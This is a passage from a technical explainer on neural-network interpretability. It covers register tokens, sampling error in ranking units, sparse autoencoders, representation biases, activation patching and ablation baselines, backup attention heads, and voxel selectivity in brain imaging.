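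Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. In networks trained with registers, the large patch tokens disappeared. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) removed the large patch tokens without retraining. In one network, fewer than ten neurons consistently had high activations where these tokens were about to appear. The researchers added one extra token, copied the neurons' highest activations into it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The stored information then moved out of the patch tokens, and the network classified images about as well as before. Setting the neurons to zero without adding the token lowered accuracy by about 20%.

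This keeps the store in the same place in every test image, so the researcher can rank the extra token's units separately and no longer mistake them for units that respond to the background.

Not every vision transformer has this problem in the same form. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, classified images from single tokens in several networks:

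| Network | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from a large token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (very large) | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S (small) | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

Some fairly small networks therefore store information this way, while DINOv2-S hardly does. PVT-b2, which shrinks its grid of tokens from stage to stage, shows the opposite pattern, in that its large tokens are worse for identifying the image but can be used to predict their position perfectly.

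Removing the large tokens may not be enough either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch whose token was most similar to the network's summary of the whole image. This patch was on the main object in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, but only 42.7% for a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the large tokens but slightly reduced the vision transformer's figure, to 41.5%.

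Shi and colleagues think that training on labels for whole images makes the network more likely to spread information about the object into the background. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of another network, the share rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. With an ordinary vision transformer, it is safer to assume that any token may contain information about the region.

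### Too few fillings

Testing all four objects in the game leaves no sampling error from the choice of fillings if those four are the only ones of interest. But when 20 photographs stand for thousands of possible objects, a different 20 would give a different variance.

For normally distributed activations, the size of this error follows from a standard result. With *m* fillings, (*m* − 1) × (sample variance)/(true variance) has a chi-squared distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of this distribution is *m* − 1 and its variance is 2(*m* − 1). Dividing its standard deviation by its mean gives

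relative standard error = √(2/(*m* − 1))

This is 32% with 20 fillings and 10% with 200. Halving the error takes about four times as many fillings.

Adding more surroundings may not help. If a unit adds the effects of the filling and the surroundings, its variance across a given set of fillings is the same whatever the surroundings. Testing the same 20 fillings in 500 mazes instead of 50 then leaves the error in the variance estimate unchanged.

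The error is much larger for units that respond rarely. For any distribution, the squared relative error is *κ*/*m* + 2/(*m* − 1), where *κ* is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much the variance depends on rare extreme values. A normal distribution has a *κ* of 0, but a unit that outputs 1 for 5% of objects and 0 for the rest has a *κ* of about 15. Its relative error is 93% with 20 fillings and 29% with 200.

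If 5% of objects activate the unit, there is also a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 fillings does, so the unit would appear not to respond to the region. Reducing this chance below 5% takes 59 randomly chosen fillings, or 299 if only 1% of objects activate the unit. For the same number of runs, it is usually better to choose a few fillings from each of many categories, which avoids testing 20 similar objects.

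### Lucky units at the top

Sampling error matters more when ranking thousands of units, because units whose variance was overestimated by chance tend to rise to the top. Suppose 10,000 units all have a true variance of 1 and their errors are independent. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.7 with 20 fillings and about 1.4 with 200. These numbers will differ for real units, whose errors are correlated because they respond to the same images.

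The remedy is to choose the top units with one set of images and measure them again with another. Units that ranked high by chance should fall back towards their true variance, while units with truly high variance should stay near the top. The second set needs new fillings as well as new surroundings, because reusing the fillings would repeat their errors.

Klotz and colleagues had a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They tried to match each labelled property, such as a striped belly, to the latents that were active on the right photographs. Even untrained autoencoders produced better matches when they were larger, because they had more latents that fit by chance. They therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size from the trained autoencoder's score.

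Another test of the matches used pairs of pictures edited so that only the property being matched changed. For one type of autoencoder, the matches on bird photographs kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but performance on the edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the matches that seemed better on the photographs therefore failed on the edited pairs.

### Codes spread over several units

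Even with perfect measurements, looking at one unit at a time can miss information that several units hold together. Let *r* and *s* be independent, each with a variance of 1, and take two units:

*u*₁ = *r* + 10*s*

*u*₂ = 10*s*

The first unit has a region variance of 1 and a surroundings variance of 100, so its variance ratio is only 0.01. The second doesn't respond to the region at all. But *u*₁ − *u*₂ = *r*, so the two units together determine the region's content exactly.

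To find such combinations, we can give each unit a weight and add up the weighted activations. If *w* is the list of weights, the region variance of this sum is *w*ᵀ*C*ᴿ*w*, and its surroundings variance is *w*ᵀ*C*ˢ*w*. Here *C*ᴿ is the covariance matrix of the units across fillings, averaged over surroundings, and *C*ˢ is their covariance matrix across surroundings, averaged over fillings. The diagonal of each matrix contains the single-unit variances from the ordinary method. The population version of the method looks for the *w* that maximises

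*w*ᵀ*C*ᴿ*w* / *w*ᵀ*C*ˢ*w*

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which gives

*C*ᴿ*w* = *ρC*ˢ*w*

where *ρ* is the variance ratio of the combination. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve. The calculation is closely related to Fisher's linear discriminant, which looks for a combination of measurements that separates groups well compared with the variation inside each group.

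In the example, every entry of *C*ˢ is 100, and *C*ᴿ has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The weights (1, −1) give a region variance of 1 and a surroundings variance of 0, so the ratio is infinite.

Too few images can also produce infinite ratios. With 50 surroundings and units that add the effects of filling and surroundings, *C*ˢ describes variation in at most 49 directions. A layer of 128 channels then has at least 79 directions in which the surroundings seem to have no effect, and some of those directions will probably respond to the fillings.

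A common remedy is to add a small number *λ* to each diagonal entry of *C*ˢ, which penalises large weights. With *λ* = 1, the best weights in the example are proportional to (101, −100). The actual ratio for this combination is 101²/100, or about 102, compared with 0.01 for the better of the two units. The combination should still be tested on new images, since a search over so many possible weights can easily fit chance patterns in the first set.

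The weights don't show which units respond to the region. In the example, *u*₂ has nearly as large a weight as *u*₁ only because it cancels the effect of the surroundings. Multiplying *C*ᴿ by *w* gives each unit's covariance with the combination across fillings. For the weights (1, −1), this gives (1, 0), which correctly identifies *u*₁ as the only unit that responds.

### Superposition

Codes may be spread over many units because a network has more features to represent than units. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks give each feature its own direction in activation space, even though the directions overlap.

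Two units can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is present, reading along the first direction gives −0.5, which the network can remove by replacing negative totals with zero. This works well if the features rarely occur together. But the first unit responds to all three features and the second responds to two, so each unit's variance when the region changes can combine the effects of several features.

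Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found evidence consistent with this in an early, 256-channel layer of a ResNet-50. They grouped similar activation patterns and used the centre of each group as a direction. The five images that most activated a direction tended to resemble each other more than the five that most activated a single channel. They measured resemblance with another network, whose choices agreed only moderately with people's, so the result is only suggestive.

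### What sparse autoencoders add

The population version finds directions for one region and one set of fillings. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions from ordinary images, and a researcher can rank its latents by region variance, just as they would rank units. This uses the same pasted images and adds only a small calculation for each one.

The latents of sparse autoencoders are often easier to understand than units. Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 latents by hand. In blind ratings of one of the networks, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the latents more interpretable than single neurons in every layer. Latents in early layers tended to respond to colours and lines, and those in later layers to objects and their parts.

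An autoencoder reproduces the original activations only approximately. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained, and a weak response to a small region could lie entirely in the unexplained part. A simple check is to subtract the reconstruction from the original activations and calculate the region variance of what is left. A high value means the latents miss some of the response to the region.

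An autoencoder may also split one property over several latents. Klotz and colleagues give the example of one latent that responds to stripes and another that responds to the belly, so neither matches "striped belly" well. Allowing up to three latents per property consistently improved the matches. A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to certain cases because more specialised latents cover them. A latent for birds might then not respond to owls, and a test that used only owls would miss it.

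Simple classifiers trained directly on the original activations recognised the labelled properties considerably better than the matched latents did, so some of the information was in the network but not in any small group of latents. Something similar could explain why the Heist researchers did not find separate latents for each object.

The list of latents also depends partly on chance. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting point, and paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the others. Li then removed one latent from the network's activations, separately removed its counterpart, and compared the effects on the output. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first.

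Across three combinations of network, layer and autoencoder size, between 12% and 70% of pairs of latents passed. None passed when Li paired latents at random, so chance doesn't explain the matches. But a latent at the top of a region ranking may have no equivalent in another autoencoder. Ranking the latents of several autoencoders would show which findings are stable.

### Simple properties take up more variance

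Finally, a network can represent two things equally reliably even though one accounts for far more of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even for new lists.

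Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the layer before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Most individual units responded to the easy answer, and even those with information about the hard answer usually varied more with the easy one.

Easy properties take up more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard property can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over more patterns of activity. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

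The networks still used the hard answer despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse either answer without changing the other by shifting the activations along that answer's direction. The hard answer needed a smaller shift.

The bias also appears in networks that process images, but its direction varies. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks, whereas shape did in ResNets, even though it was the slowest property to learn. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, the properties of single objects accounted for more variance than the comparisons in both kinds of network. These differences had mostly disappeared by the layer before the output.

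No fixed correction will work for every network, and the variance ratio doesn't solve the problem, because a strong response to colour raises its numerator. Varying one property at a time works better. Suppose one unit's activation is 3*c* + *h* and another's is *h*, where *c* is +1 or −1 depending on an object's colour and *h* is independently +1 or −1 depending on its shape. Across all four combinations, the region variances are 10 and 1 (dividing by the number of fillings), so the first unit looks ten times as responsive. If every object has the same colour, both variances are 1, which shows that the two units respond equally to shape.

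## Does the network use the units that vary most?

Changing the image shows only that the change reaches a unit, and a unit can respond strongly to the region without affecting the output. Suppose *r* is +1 when the region holds a gem and −1 when it holds a key, and *s* depends only on the surroundings. Two units have activations of 10*r* and *r*, and the network's output is

0 × 10*r* + 2 × *r* + *s*

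The two units have region variances of 100 and 1, so the first ranks higher. But its outgoing weight is zero, so its activation doesn't affect the output. All the output's information about the region comes from the second unit.

More generally, if a unit feeds a linear output with weight *w*, and a researcher replaces its activation with the one for another randomly chosen filling, the average squared change in the output is

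2*w*² × region variance

This is 0 for the first unit and 8 for the second. A region variance of zero rules a unit out for the images tested, since the replacement is the same as the original. A high variance only makes it a candidate, because the ranking doesn't depend on *w*.

### Inserting activations from another filling

The test images already contain what activation resampling needs. Let *x* be a maze with a key in the square and *x′* the same maze with a gem. The researcher copies the activations of the candidate units, such as the top ten in the ranking, from the run on *x′* into the run on *x*. If *y* is the output, the score mentioned earlier, which compares the effect with the whole gap between the two runs, is

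(*y* with inserted activations − *y(x)*) / (*y(x′)* − *y(x)*)

A score of 1 therefore means the inserted activations had the same effect as replacing the key with the gem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises its results the same way.

Here is a made-up example, in which *y* is the network's score for moving towards the square minus its score for moving away:

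| Activations inserted into the run with the key | *y* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top ten units, from the gem in the same maze | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Ten random units, from the gem in the same maze | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| Ten units with low region variance, from the gem in the same maze | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top ten units, from a key in a different maze | −0.6 | 0.10 |
| The whole layer, from the gem in the same maze | 3.0 | 1 |

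The random units show how much of the effect would come from inserting any ten activations. They should come from the same layer as the candidates.

The ten low-variance units are a weaker control because their activations hardly differ between the two runs, so inserting them can hardly affect the output. Inserting all the units outside the top ten at once is more informative. If their weights are equal and their effects add, two hundred units that each change by 0.1 can move the output as much as one unit that changes by 20. Such a group could easily matter, because a network can rely on a property that accounts for little of its activation variance.

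The different maze tests whether the top units also carry information about the surroundings. The 11% in Mini and colleagues' cheese experiment came from a control of this kind. The last row checks the code, because replacing the whole layer must give a score of exactly 1 if no connections bypass it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, when the inserted activations push the output the wrong way or too far. Scores become unreliable when *y(x)* and *y(x′)* are nearly equal, because the score then divides by a number close to zero, so it's best to choose pairs of fillings that give clearly different outputs.

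Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two of the network's raw scores, as in the table, rather than a probability. If the probability of a move is already 1%, a unit can lower it by at most one percentage point, so that effect is easy to miss.

They also found that the replacement input affects the results. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a language model, the largest effect was two to five times higher if they corrupted the subject of a sentence with random noise than if they swapped in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal processing, which is another reason to use realistic fillings.

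### Why both directions matter

Inserting the gem's activations into the key's run can give a different result from inserting the key's activations into the gem's run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two simple circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Suppose two units are each 1 for a gem and 0 for a key.

If the output is 1 when *either* unit is 1, inserting one unit's gem activation into the key's run changes the output from 0 to 1. Inserting one unit's key activation into the gem's run doesn't change the output, because the other unit is still 1. If the output is 1 only when *both* units are 1, only the second insertion changes the output. A researcher who tries only one direction could therefore conclude that neither unit matters.

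Testing every unit separately also takes a forward pass per unit for each pair of images. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a faster approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies each unit's change in activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that unit, so a single backward pass is enough to estimate every unit's effect. This works well for choosing a shortlist of units, which the researcher can then test exactly.

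### An example from a counting network

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran a very similar experiment to this one. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background, which it did perfectly. They made pairs of images that differed only in whether certain objects were present, and at each layer copied tokens from the run on one image into the run on the other.

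In early layers, copying the token of a second object into the run with one object changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, as expected.

In the middle layers, they copied the token of the *first* object, which was the same in both images. This also changed the answer from 1 to 2, so by then the token contained some information about the other object. In the last layers, simple classifiers could read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying these tokens no longer affected the answer, and only copying the token that summarises the whole image did.

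The late object tokens are a real example of the unit with no outgoing weight. Their activations must depend on how many objects are present, so some of their units would probably have high region variance for a square where an object appears or disappears. But a standard vision transformer predicts from the summary token alone, so after the last attention step the other tokens cannot affect the output.

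The middle-layer effects were also incomplete. In one test with four objects, Huang and Chang started from an image that contained only the rectangle and inserted the rectangle's token from the full image. The network's answer rose from 1 to 2 at some layers but never reached 4. They tested 20 pairs of images in total, all with one network.

### Setting units to zero or to their average

Many researchers instead remove a unit by setting its activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

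Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for a key and 6 for a gem. Setting it to zero in the maze with the gem doesn't just remove the information that the object is a gem. It gives the later layers a value that is even further from 6 than the key's. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale:

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Here *v* is the inserted value, *m* is the midpoint of the unit's activations for the two inputs, and Δ is its activation for the other input minus its activation for the current one. In the example, *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 6 gives *λ* = 1, setting it to the midpoint gives *λ* = 0, and setting it to the key's activation of 2 gives *λ* = −1. Setting it to zero gives *λ* = −2, which is as far past the key's activation as the key's activation is from the midpoint.

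Setting a unit to its average over many images can cause similar trouble. If the average is 20, but the unit is at 50 in this maze and the region only moves it by 2, most of the change from 50 to 20 has nothing to do with the region. The unit's average over the fillings in the same maze, which is a row mean in the earlier tables, is a better choice for the region method because it removes only the information about the region. For a linear output, the average squared change is then *w*² × region variance, half as much as with resampling. This average may still be a value the unit never takes, such as 2 for a unit whose activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8.

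Studies disagree about whether setting activations to zero or to their average does more damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that setting channels to their averages hurt a convolutional network more than setting them to zero. This is probably because zero is a common activation in such networks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero did more damage in transformers, and more components had to be kept to maintain high performance.

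The choice of replacement can also decide whether an explanation seems to work. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes tests that keep only the components thought to produce a prediction and replace everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when it came from another input. Zeroing also removes components that oppose the prediction, which makes the remaining ones look more capable of producing it than they are.

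*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the replacement that harms performance least, so that the remaining harm comes mostly from losing the information. This helps test whether a network needs a unit at all. Resampling tests more directly whether the network uses a unit's response to the region, because only the region's content differs between the two runs.

### Do selective units matter more?

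Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's importance can be predicted from its responses. They measured *class selectivity*, which is

(*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)

Here *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

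A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on small photographs, so more selective channels tended to matter less there. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers.

But overall performance may be the wrong thing to measure, because a unit can matter for only a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15% for bedrooms and 23% for youth hostels. A drop of 23 percentage points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

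For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class. The more selective a channel was, the larger this drop tended to be. Removing the five most important channels for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

These results are consistent if we consider average accuracy separately from accuracy on particular classes. For the region method, they suggest measuring an output that the region's content should affect, using images where the content does affect it. Averaging over every maze could hide the effect of a unit that matters only when a gem is nearby.

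Class selectivity is measured by comparing whole photographs, so the correlations may not hold for region variance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later.

### Copies and counterweights

A unit can seem unimportant because other units carry the same property. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing any one of these units may have little effect, even when the property is essential.

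They therefore penalised class selectivity during training instead of removing units. In one network, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%. This shows that a network can learn to do without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

Other units can also compensate after a researcher removes one. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, which can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that copy information between words, help produce the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's preference for the right name is originally 2.57 and changes by only 0.28 when all three are removed. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing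 both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

To find the backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head other than the three main ones, first with the main heads in place and then without them. They ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they replaced the three main heads in this test with three others whose removal caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing.

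Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account of why compensation happens. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true, and gradually replaced the signal in one or two key neurons with its opposite. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 reliably changed their contribution to the answer. Fifty-two of these opposed the key neurons and 16 reinforced them. The changes were close to linear, which suggests that the opposing components were already counteracting the signal, rather than starting to do so only after it was altered.

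This account fits seven of the ten heads that could be tested in the GPT-2 circuit. The others could still include true backups. All this work concerns language models, but the arithmetic isn't specific to language.

For example, suppose a unit *u* feeds the output with a weight of 3, and a later unit *v* = −2*u* feeds it with a weight of 1. If the inserted activation raises *u* by 1, the output rises by only 3 − 2 = 1, which is the total effect of *u*. If the researcher also holds *v* at its original value, the output rises by 3, which is the direct effect of *u*. The two effects can differ, so both are worth measuring. The region variance of *v* is four times that of *u*, although *v* only weakens the effect of *u* on the output.

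### Grouping units by their inputs or their outputs

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two ways of describing units across a whole layer. They trained 270 small networks to read handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers measured how similar each pair of units in a layer was in four ways:

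- whether their activations varied together across images
- whether they were sensitive to the same changes in the pixels
- whether changing them affected the same values in the last layer
- whether the effect of one on the network's error depended on the other

The first two measures describe how units respond to inputs, and the last two describe how they affect outputs. Lange and colleagues used each measure with and without an adjustment for scale, which gave eight versions. For each version, they divided the layer into groups by maximising *Q*, the score that Béna and Goodman used for wiring, but calculated it from the similarity between units instead of their connections. They then compared the groupings on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1.

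They expected all eight versions to give similar groups. The versions based on inputs mostly agreed with each other, as did those based on outputs, but there was little agreement between the two families. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly.

Region variance belongs to the first family, so this result is a good reason not to infer a unit's role from its responses. However, it doesn't show that the units that vary most have little effect. Two units could respond to different parts of a digit and both raise the network's score for "8". They would be grouped separately by input but together by output, and the network would use both. The networks were also tiny, and the task of reading single digits has no obvious division into parts.

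Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made units within a group behave almost identically. Removing one unit at a time from such a network is especially likely to underestimate each unit's importance.

### False positives in brain imaging

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when looking for the parts of the brain that represent a concept. They often show people pictures in a scanner and pick out the *voxels*, small volumes of brain tissue, that respond most strongly to a category such as faces. But a voxel that responds to pictures of surfing might be responding to the water in them.

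*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated test for this called BrainTRACE (BrainCause in an earlier version). For each of 260 concepts, it generates 200 pictures of the concept and about 80 to 100 pictures of related things. For "person surfing", the related things include a beach and a man fishing. It also edits 50 of the concept pictures, in up to ten ways each, to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. A model trained on brain scans then predicts how each voxel would respond.

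BrainTRACE gives each voxel a specificity score, which is the average of two differences. The first is between the voxel's average response to the concept and its response to the ten related pictures that activate it most. The second is between its response to each original picture and its response to the edited version that activates it most.

Golbari and colleagues first tested the voxels that an earlier, activation-based method had chosen for one person. For 73.4% of concepts, these voxels responded strongly to the concept but had a negative specificity score on new pictures. Choosing voxels by specificity reduced this share to 23% and raised the share of concepts that passed from 26.6% to 38.7%.

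These seem to be shares of all 260 concepts. If so, the new method chose no voxels for the remaining 38%. Of the concepts for which it did choose voxels, about 37% still failed. This is a large improvement, but part of it comes from choosing voxels for fewer concepts.

The test is also strict. Suppose a voxel's responses average 1 for surfing and 0 for 100 related pictures, with a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest responses to the related pictures will average about 1.7, so the voxel gets −0.7 on that half of the score, even though it responds more to surfing on average. Some of the "false positives" may therefore be real but modest preferences.

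Real brain scans give the new method some support. For the 50 best concepts across four people, its voxels scored 0.71 on related pictures that people saw in the scanner, compared with 0.27 for the earlier method. But nobody saw the edited pictures in the scanner, so the results for those depend entirely on the predictive model.

A second study, by Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026), has the same limitation. In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, they identified features that seemed to drive a voxel and edited them into or out of pictures. Their model's predicted responses moved in the expected direction, but the model explained 30% of the variance in real responses on average, so the edits are better evidence about the model than about the brain.

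The percentages don't apply to artificial networks, where researchers can record every activation exactly and don't need a second model to predict it. The warning against relying on strong activation is still relevant, most of all to feature visualisation and strongly activating photographs. The region method already makes the kind of comparison that BrainTRACE gets from edited pictures. It could also use related pictures, by including fillings that are easily confused with the object of interest, such as a piece of coloured glass alongside the gem.

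Neither brain study changed brain activity, so neither could test whether the rest of the brain uses a voxel's response. In an artificial network, researchers can test whether the rest of the network uses certain units' responses by replacing them with those units' activations from another filling of the region.
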